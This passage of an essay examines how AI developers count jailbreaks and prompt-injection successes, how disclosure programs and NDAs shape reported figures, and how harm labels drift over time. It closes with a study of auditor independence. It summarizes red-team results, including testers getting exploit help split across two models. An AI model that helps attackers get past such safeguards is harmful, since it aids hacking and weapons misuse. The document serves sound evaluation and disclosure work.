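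That conclusion depends on which of their definitions one uses. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority of target queries" in a field, while the 2025 paper required the *vast* majority. The high-risk attack must have answered six or seven of the eight questions, which is a majority and arguably a vast one. So the number of universal jailbreaks is either zero or one. To their credit, the researchers report both results, but the abstract gives only the first.

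They also compare the new system with their version of the old one, on which attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, one would expect 3.7 in the new system's 198,000 attempts, and attackers found one. That is encouraging, but a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time even if nothing had improved. Between the two tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the reward for universal attacks and cut the reward for narrower ones. These changes make sense if the aim is to find universal jailbreaks, but they make the two rates less comparable.

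According to another footnote, no attack in the bounty got an intermediate version of the system to answer all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that finds nothing is therefore evidence about what its participants could do for the money and time on offer. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes for AI testing, along with FAR.AI, for attacking various versions of the system, but don't report these groups' results separately.

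### What the latest system cards count

By the release of Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had moved from a yes-or-no definition to a severity scale, at least for attacks that seek help with hacking. The scale has four parts: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what they could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily a malicious person could get hold of it. Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that scores high on all four, and says it has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

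This is more informative than "universal", because a jailbreak that works on everything but provides nothing beyond a web search isn't much of a threat. However, a developer could truthfully report "no critical jailbreak" even if its model had several serious ones. For example, a powerful jailbreak known only to one intelligence service might not count as critical because hardly anyone else could obtain it, but it would become more severe if somebody published it.

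According to the system card, Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits, or working attacks, for software flaws that were already public. It reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that all 11 consisted of help that its policy allows. In one, the model had found and patched a flaw. By Anthropic's account, each request in the other ten was defensive or educational when taken alone, and six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

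Anthropic judges Fable 5.1 by what it was asked and what it answered. The owner of an attacked server would judge by what the attacker ended up with, and would probably count the four cases. Anthropic replies that it expects less capable models to do about as well unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little. That prediction is easy to test by giving the weaker model the same four tasks by itself. If it fails, Fable 5.1 did add something that matters, whatever the policy permits. Anthropic did at least describe the sessions, which allows outsiders to disagree with its judgment.

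Some of Anthropic's internal tests leave less room for dispute about whether an attack worked. In one, a model without safety training plays the attacker and may call the guarded model up to 400 times. A program then checks whether the attack achieved its goal inside a sealed test environment, though Anthropic still chooses which goals to include. Anthropic changed the tasks for this test in September and reran three earlier models on the new version to keep the scores comparable.

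Prompt injection figures are even harder to compare, partly because companies use the term for different things. OpenAI uses it for two kinds of attack, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, which is close to what most people call a jailbreak. An indirect injection is contained in something the model reads. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red and on 3.77% of indirect ones. The second rate is about 75 times the first, and a company could describe either as its "prompt injection" rate.

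The setting and the number of attempts can matter even more. VentureBeat reviewed the figures in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, 200 attempts produced no successes. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published all of these results, including the unfavorable ones.

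Later models did much better. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could still be about 2%. On Gray Swan's outside benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra. It protects Astra in three layers: the model's own refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abuse. The figure appears to cover only the first layer, so a classifier might still have stopped a request that the model didn't refuse. Anthropic's outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its filters on and were looking for working exploits. Comparing the two companies' results would therefore mean comparing one layer with a whole system.

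OpenAI's safety overview for Astra calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and a program of internal and external "testing and remediation". Remediation implies that the testers found things to fix. An outsider would learn more from the number of jailbreaks they found, and the rule for deciding which ones needed fixing, than from the word "significantly".

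### The same answer under different policies

All of these tests take a company's policy as given, and policies differ. The most thorough attempt to collect them, a taxonomy called AIR 2024, is now two years old. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a safety test on it in *AIR-BENCH 2024*. The taxonomy merges the risks found in eight regulatory documents from the European Union, the United States and China and in 16 policies from nine AI companies into 314 narrow categories, grouped into 45 broader ones.

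Zeng and colleagues checked three prominent benchmarks of the time against the list's 45 broader categories, and none covered them all. SALAD-Bench, which combined eight older test sets, covered 32, HEx-PHI covered 23 and HarmBench covered 12. All three benchmarks had drawn on company policies for their categories. None included automated decision-making, such as having a model decide who gets a loan, although regulators in all three jurisdictions name it as a risk. The user in that example would be a bank, a paying customer that doesn't look much like an attacker.

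Zeng and colleagues then put 5,694 risky requests to 22 models. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of them, and Databricks's DBRX Instruct refused 15%. Some of that gap surely reflects weak safeguards, but the list combines risks from 24 documents, so a model could do badly on it while following its own developer's policy perfectly. Zeng and colleagues say that refusing everything may not be ideal, since requirements vary by jurisdiction and use.

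Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, with strong safeguards, and as Mythos, with looser ones for organizations it has vetted. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in November. The same answer about hacking can therefore count as a jailbreak when an anonymous user gets it from Fable, but as ordinary service when an approved security team gets it from Mythos. Anthropic also draws the line by task. Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, may look for flaws in source code for any user, but its filters block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only the compiled version. This distinction is sensible, though another company could draw it elsewhere.

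A filter doesn't block exactly what the policy forbids. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and when they did, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Someone who gets Fable 5 to answer one of those harmless requests has beaten the filter without obtaining anything the policy forbids.

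Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an AI hacker claimed to have broken it with prompts alone, and Anthropic answered that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In the Amazon case, Anthropic argued that the bypass had gone no further than the filter's extra margin. But the company offers that margin as part of its protection, so people relying on it had reason to care that someone had got into it.

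### Which reports a company will accept

Someone who finds a jailbreak without being on contract depends on the company's willingness to hear about it. Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety research program MATS and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, think most companies make reporting far too hard. They reviewed the reporting rules in August for *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) and found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted into the program, sign a non-disclosure agreement and be graded against a rubric they cannot see.

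Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other problems with the content a model produces from their disclosure programs. Those programs cover conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to another user's account. This probably favors reports of prompt injection over reports of jailbreaks, because an injection that ends in stolen data looks more like a conventional security problem than a model explaining how to build a weapon does.

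Google says jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure program because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It points people to the feedback tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting unlawful material. Neither had space to explain how a jailbreak works, and neither came with a promise that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports both sides a little, since its new filter was ready in under three weeks but interfered with harmless requests.

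SpaceXAI's bounty rules put "model issues" out of scope and refer people to a safety email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including a redacted one of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one man's account, and the company may have acted without telling him, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

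A company may also have a legal reason to prefer not knowing its models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer which documents these risks may create evidence for people who later sue it. If so, putting jailbreaks out of scope reduces both the company's paperwork and its legal exposure. No one has shown that any particular company excludes jailbreaks for this reason.

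The confidentiality terms get the sharpest criticism. Anthropic's CBRN bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a researcher should keep quiet until the company has had time to fix the problem, but they object to silence with no end date. The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, because they are unclear on this point.

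Permanent NDAs affect the published scores too. After the 2025 challenge, outsiders could question Anthropic's ruling that two of the four winning methods were not universal, because Anthropic had announced it. If a developer rejects a report covered by an NDA, the person who submitted it can't show it to anyone else for a second opinion. People who refuse to sign often post their jailbreaks on social media, where the public sees them before the developer has fixed anything.

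Anthropic has shown that other terms are possible. After the dispute over Fable 5, it opened an unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can join without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic was more open here because of government pressure, and the timing is consistent with that. Another possible explanation is that the details of a software flaw do much less damage once the software's owner has patched it, while instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous permanently.

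### How software security handles the same conflict

Software companies also have an interest in their flaws being judged minor, and they also make the first judgment. The CVE Program, which assigns identification numbers to publicly known software flaws, lets many vendors number the flaws in their own products. A vendor can therefore decide that a reported bug is not a vulnerability and decline to number it. But a researcher who disagrees can appeal to a higher body in the program, and if the two sides still disagree, the public record can carry a "disputed" tag.

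Researchers can also report flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, which has taken such reports since 1988. It contacts every affected vendor, arranges a period of secrecy while they work on a fix, and then publishes an advisory, so no vendor can suppress the finding permanently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, which would grade reports by one standard and publish figures on how severe the jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released a first attempt, FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's existing process, but it works only if developers choose to take part.

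Jailbreaks are harder to verify than software bugs. A third party can usually test a claim that a bug lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. But a third party can reproduce a model's answer and still not know whether it counts as a jailbreak, because that depends on a policy. A clearinghouse would have to adopt some company's policy or write its own. For hacking, the severity scale that Anthropic worked on with Amazon, Microsoft and Google now provides a starting point. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want something similar for other catastrophic risks.

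Developers have good reasons to keep the decision. They know their products, and outsiders sometimes report things that aren't breaks, as with the session in which Fable 5.1 found a flaw and patched it. It also took someone who could see the deployment to work out that the apparent universal jailbreak of 2025 came from the 128 extra tokens. And a company has the right to decide what it will sell. A firm that serves security teams and one that serves schools should have different rules, and an outsider with a single standard would get at least one of them wrong. These reasons explain why developers want their own experts to read the transcripts, but they don't entitle a company to call a model "robust" without saying which rules it has in mind.

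The strongest argument is the danger of publishing details. For weapons, it applies to the rubric as well as the jailbreak, because a checklist of the facts that make an answer useful to a weapon-maker would also help someone build a weapon. But Anthropic gave participants in its later bounty rounds some earlier questions with their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this improved the reports. The company can evidently share such material with people it has vetted. These could include an independent expert, who could hear appeals from rejected bounty hunters without anything dangerous becoming public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this. The company could still overrule the expert, but its leadership would have to approve each overrule, and the company would publish how many there were.

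## Do harm labels stay the same over time?

Label drift is a change over time in the label that the same text receives. It can halve a model's reported attack success rate, for example from 2% one year to 1% the next, even if the model hasn't changed. A company can conclude from such a drop that its model has become harder to attack only if "success" meant the same thing in both years.

Outsiders can rarely see drift in developers' scores because they don't have the model answers that were scored. The best-documented case of drift is in the scoring of rude website comments, an older problem, where researchers had the texts and could score them again.

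### A free score for rudeness

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. It trained the model behind the service on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

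Researchers adopted Perspective for practical reasons. Someone who studies a language model may have hundreds of thousands of answers to grade. Paying people to read them is slow and expensive, and reading a lot of vile text can damage their mental health. Perspective was free and gave researchers a common measure. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mention Perspective.

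This work produced RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. The dataset splits each sentence in two and includes Perspective's score for each half. To test a language model, researchers give it the first half of a sentence and have Perspective score the continuation it writes. A score above 0.5 counts as toxic.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same sentences with Perspective for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The dataset was built to include 25,000 full sentences that scored above 0.75, but only 5,228 still did.

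Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. A question about developing an "IoT product" (a device that connects to the internet) fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the start of a definition of arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11. In the other direction, 232 prompts were relabelled as toxic, including several in which the old model had missed a swear word because it was fused with another word.

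These examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, so they show the old model's worst errors. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the roughly 10,000 prompts that stopped being labeled toxic. This could mean that the new model no longer treats the mention of a group as an insult, but it could also mean that it misses some real insults. Someone would have to read a random sample of those prompts to find out. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) had already found that Perspective scored short phrases about identity much as it had in 2017, though it had improved in other ways.

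### What rescoring did to the rankings

HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, is a public benchmark from Stanford that adds new models as they come out. To measure toxicity, it gave each model 1,000 prompts from the dataset and used Perspective to score the continuations. It scored each model when it was added and did not rescore it later, so models added in different months could have been scored by different versions of Perspective.

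Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because others moved past it. Most of these changes are small in absolute terms and matter mainly because so many models were within a few points of each other. The least toxic models hardly moved. Several of them belonged to Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, so their employer had little to gain from the rescoring.

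Drift can also give newer methods an unfair advantage. A team with a new method for making models less toxic will score its own results with the current version of Perspective, but it may copy its rivals' figures from older papers. If Perspective has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method appears better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one such paper, on a method called UDDIA, which had appeared only a few months earlier. On a measure of each prompt's worst continuation, UDDIA's figure dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once all the methods had scores from the same date, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison. This can happen without any cheating, since Jigsaw had told users that scores might change without notice.

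Rescoring only the continuations doesn't fully solve the problem. The benchmark reports results separately for toxic and harmless prompts, and it groups the prompts by their old scores. Perspective now scores about half of the "toxic" group as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to produce harmless continuations. A study that combines old scores for prompts with new scores for continuations therefore makes models look less toxic than a consistent study would.

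### One tool as target and standard

Some developers, including Google, have also used Perspective to filter training data, dropping text that it scores as toxic. If researchers then grade the finished model with Perspective, the grade can't reveal the filter's mistakes, because Perspective makes the same mistakes when grading. For example, if it wrongly flags harmless writing about gay people, the filter removes that writing and the model learns to say less about the subject. The model then gets a good grade partly because it avoids the subject.

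Such mistakes can be large. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and had Perspective score both versions. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. The gap probably didn't come from translation software softening the insults, because the researchers got similar results when they translated Italian tweets into both languages, and the Italian originals scored about the same as their English versions. A moderator using the 0.7 cutoff that Jigsaw recommends would remove about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their translations. German summaries of Wikipedia pages also scored higher than English ones.

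A constant bias toward scoring German text as too toxic causes drift when someone corrects it, because every German figure drops at once. Even uncorrected, the bias can be mistaken for drift. If a website gained German users, its measured toxicity rate would rise even if everyone on it were as polite as before.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. Researchers have saved Perspective scores for millions of existing texts, but from January 2027 nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's answers, so moving to any replacement will break the continuity of the labels.

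### Four causes of drift

A text's label can change because a company rewrites its policy, somebody retrains the classifier, different people do the labeling, or the words come to mean something else. Each cause needs a different remedy. After a policy change, a tester can score the same answers under both sets of rules. After a retraining, the tester needs access to the old classifier, which Jigsaw didn't provide. When the annotators change, the new ones can relabel a batch that their predecessors labeled. If the language has changed, the old labels may be out of date, and returning to them would be a mistake.

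The causes also overlap. A retrained classifier has often learned from new annotators following new instructions, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell how much each change affected them.

### Longer lists of harms

Policy changes are the easiest to document because companies publish their taxonomies. Meta has published several for Llama Guard, a family of classifiers it releases for checking chatbots' inputs and outputs. *Llama Guard* (2023) explains that Meta wrote a sample taxonomy because there was no single standard. *R-Judge* (2024) lists the six categories in Llama Guard's taxonomy: violence and hate, sexual content, guns, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning.

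Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. It added categories including privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice, and no longer had a separate one for guns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 13 categories for Llama Guard 3, taken from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Meta's current documentation lists 14, the last of which is abuse of code interpreters, tools that run code written by a model. The list may well change again, since *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) says that its taxonomy will need frequent updates.

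The first Llama Guard taxonomy has no obvious place for an answer that recommends a dose of a common medicine, but Llama Guard 2 rules out specialized medical advice. Llama Guard 3 added a category for false information about how, when and where to vote, so it covers a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election, which no category in Llama Guard 2 does. Someone who tested an unchanged chatbot with each version in turn would probably see the share of its answers labeled unsafe rise.

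Even the version number doesn't fully identify the rules, because users can write their own category descriptions into the classifier's instructions. The training labels for Llama Guard 3 also came partly from the model it was built to guard, Llama 3, which labeled generated answers and helped clean the data. Meta's own model therefore influenced what "unsafe" meant in practice, along with the written list.

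OpenAI's Moderation service, which scored the same Llama-3 answers so differently from HarmBench, has also changed. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes a release that rewrote the service's policy to add two categories for advice on wrongdoing, with and without violence, such as "how to shoplift". The same release included a retrained classifier with recalibrated scores and better accuracy in most languages, so a company with many users in India could have seen its harm rate change even if none of its content fell into the new categories.

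OpenAI is more open about versions than Jigsaw was. Its *Moderation* guide warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules relying on its scores may need recalibration. The model also has a dated name, which OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still uses in June 2026. But the guide's code examples use the "latest" model, so a researcher who copies them gets whichever version is current that day. To make the study repeatable, the researcher would have to record the dated name.

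### Meta's narrower rule on hate

Self-interest doesn't easily explain why a developer would lengthen its list of harms, since a longer list makes its model look worse. Meta, by contrast, narrowed the rules for its social networks. On January 7, 2025, it rewrote its section on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, notes that the new text drops every mention of offline violence. It also explicitly allows users to call people mentally ill on the basis of their gender or sexual orientation. Fortune (2025) reported that Holocaust denial and blackface remained banned.

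Meta's main measure of harm is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. It estimates prevalence from a labeled sample of content. Narrowing a rule can therefore lower prevalence even if people see the same posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments about members of the US Congress before and after Meta reduced content moderation. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman responds that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025.

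Both could be right. The Center counted comments about a small group of politicians, and that count can rise simply because people comment more. Meta's figure covers everything on its networks, under Meta's rules, and compares different parts of 2025, nearly all of which came after the rewrite. So the spokesman's statement may be a fair comparison under one set of rules without showing whether users saw more of what Meta banned in 2024.

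Meta did report changes for other kinds of content, and it usually explained them. The table lists the changes it highlighted. Those for early 2025 come from a passage that the digital rights group SMEX quotes. The rest come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

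| Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | Bullying on Facebook, 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Q2 2025 | Nudity on Instagram, up | Better measurement |
| Q2 2025 | Violent content on Facebook, up | Changes meant to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content on both, and bullying on Facebook, up | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
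| Q4 2025 | Nudity on Instagram, 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | New reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook, 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| H1 2026 | Nudity on Facebook, 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| H1 2026 | Violent content on Facebook, 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta credits both falls to its own technology. It attributes most of the rises to measurement or events, and blames its own enforcement for only one. Readers cannot check any of these explanations, though each is plausible. Better-trained reviewers tend to find more violations, and wars produce violent videos.

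The reported prevalence of violent content on Facebook was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 and had roughly tripled by the middle of 2026. Over that period, Meta has cited real-world events and fewer wrongful removals as causes, which would mean that users saw more violent content. It has also cited new reviewer training, which would mean that the figure rose because reviewers labeled content differently. Meta doesn't say in its summaries how much each contributed. In March 2026, it also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next reports onward. If it kept to that plan, the latest figures were also measured differently from the earlier ones.

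SMEX makes a different criticism, that looser enforcement detects fewer violations and so hides a larger rise. This is a good objection to counts of removed posts but a weaker one to prevalence, because Meta labels a sample whether or not its filters have flagged anything in it. The prevalence figure can still change if the rule or the people who apply it change.

### New readers and new meanings

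Instagram's nudity figures are probably the clearest case of drift caused by annotators. Meta highlighted a rise in three consecutive quarters and attributed each one wholly or largely to how it measures. It said there was "no actual increase in views" of such content behind the Q2 2025 rise. The Q4 rise was about 50%, based on the midpoints of the ranges. Meta attributed all of it to retraining reviewers and reorganizing their work, which, if correct, means the earlier figures were too low.

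Research on annotators suggests that harm labels can shift when the people assigning them change. Pozzobon and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that people from different identity groups perceive toxicity differently, and Binns and colleagues, who found differences between men and women. Waseem showed that expertise also matters. The overall rate changes when a new group of annotators differs systematically from the old one, for example because the company has moved the work to another country or begun to hire specialists. Disagreement between individuals isn't enough to cause drift. The parents who judged child-safety cases in *CAREBench* often disagreed with one another, but if a company replaced them with a similar group of parents, the overall rate would stay about the same.

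Changes in how people use words are harder to measure because they have no release date. People reclaim slurs and invent code words to get past filters. Nogara and colleagues cite a study of German Telegram posts in which well-known antisemitic codes substantially reduced Perspective's toxicity scores. As more people adopt such codes, an unchanged classifier will detect less and less hate.

Facts can also go out of date. A chatbot that told a US user to vote on November 5 was right in 2024. In 2026 the election was on November 3, so the same answer would have broken Llama Guard's rule on elections. In that case, the label should change.

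### How much of a fall comes from the labels?

When a policy has changed, a company can roughly estimate how much its harm labels changed by using a control set, a fixed collection of answers that it scores again whenever its rules or its judge change. Suppose the invented chatbot company reports an attack success rate of 2.0% one year and 1.0% the next, and it rewrote its policy in between. The old rules flag 100 of the 5,000 old answers in its control set, and the new rules flag 60.

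If the model had behaved exactly as before, the new rules would have been expected to give

2.0% × 60/100 = 1.2%

The reported rate fell by 1.0 percentage point. About 0.8 points of that come from changes in the labels, so only about 0.2 points could come from improvement in the model.

The calculation assumes that the control set contains the same mix of harms as the test. The total of 60 could come from 100 flagged answers split evenly between fraud and insults, if the new policy still forbids all 50 fraud answers but only 10 of the insults. But if 90% of the successful attacks in the first year's test concerned fraud and the rest were insults, unchanged behavior would score 2.0% × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2), or 1.84%. The labels would then account for only 0.16 points of the fall, and the model would have improved a lot. The totals of 100 and 60 are the same in both cases, so a company that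 publishes only those two numbers hasn't shown how much of the fall comes from the labels.

The set also has to include answers that the old rules didn't flag. If the company had kept only the 100 flagged answers, the new rules could never increase the count, and the count would miss any newly forbidden behavior. The attacks, the number of attempts and the judge's accuracy also have to stay the same from one year to the next. Another problem is that 100 flagged answers is a small number. If the 60 are a subset of the 100, the 95% interval for the share still flagged under the new rules runs from about 50% to 70%. That puts the expected score between 1.0%, which would mean the model hasn't improved, and 1.4%.

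A company that still has all the answers from the first year can avoid most of these assumptions by relabeling those answers under the new rules. Anthropic did something close to this when it reran three earlier models on its revised attack test. OpenAI's advice not to compare system cards is honest, but it leaves readers unable to see a trend over time.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set for benchmarks like HELM. The organizers would rescore it each time they add a model, and if the scores had changed, they would either rescore every earlier model or mark the old results as outdated. Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring. However, a developer can train on a public control set, and any control set becomes less representative as attackers find new methods and new models answer in a different style.

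### Correction or flattery?

A control set measures how much the labels changed, but not whether the change was justified. When Perspective stopped flagging an Indonesian football club, it corrected an error. If a developer redefined fraud so that its chatbot's usual failures no longer counted, the score would also fall, but only to make the developer look better. A single change can also correct an error and make the developer look better, since removing false alarms lowers the developer's own score.

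Readers who don't know which label is old and which is new can judge which one fits a text better. Nearly all of them would choose the new score for the sentence about the football club. This works when the texts are public, as they were for RealToxicityPrompts, and when only the classifier has changed, not the definition. It is harder to judge between labels when the policy itself has been rewritten. A reader can confirm that a post calling gay people mentally ill broke Meta's rules in 2024 and was allowed in 2025, but, as with the two fraud policies, that doesn't show which rule is right, and neither do Meta's motives for the change.

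Knowing where a company looked for errors would be more revealing, because a team that rereads only the flagged answers, as the invented company's staff did, can only lower the score. Perspective's 10,000 changes in one direction and 232 in the other could have come from a search like that, or the old model may have flagged far too much. An outsider can't tell which without Jigsaw's training records.

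Self-interest alone doesn't explain the direction of these changes. The additions to Llama Guard and to OpenAI's Moderation service make models look worse. But these tools are also for other people's products, so a stricter list hurts Meta and OpenAI less than a stricter test in a system card would. Meta's rule on hateful conduct probably lowered the measured prevalence of that conduct, while its reviewer training raised the figures for nudity. Publishing the higher figures seems to go against Meta's interest, but Meta also explained that little or nothing had got worse, which made them much easier to admit.

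## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor can check a company's figures for readers who can't check them themselves. US law has required this for listed companies' accounts since the 1930s, and buyers and regulators rely on similar checks for food, timber and factory emissions. But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no market that worked any other way. The auditor is called independent because it belongs to a separate firm, but that firm wants the client to hire it again.

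### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

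The system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

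The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, four things changed over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
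- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particulates, which are soot and dust, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If the plants had been aiming to keep emissions just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have bunched there too.

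Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some auditors apparently still made up numbers, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so the improvement can't have come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Firms that reported truthfully for one plant were falsifying readings for another, depending on how they got the job.

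Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. The size of the average fall is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

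Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial doesn't show how much random assignment or pooled pay would achieve alone. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with some rechecking. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped by itself, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

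A developer that paid its evaluators through an independent fund, but still chose them and had nobody recheck their work, would therefore be using an arrangement that the Gujarat trial did not test.

### Who pays for a bond rating

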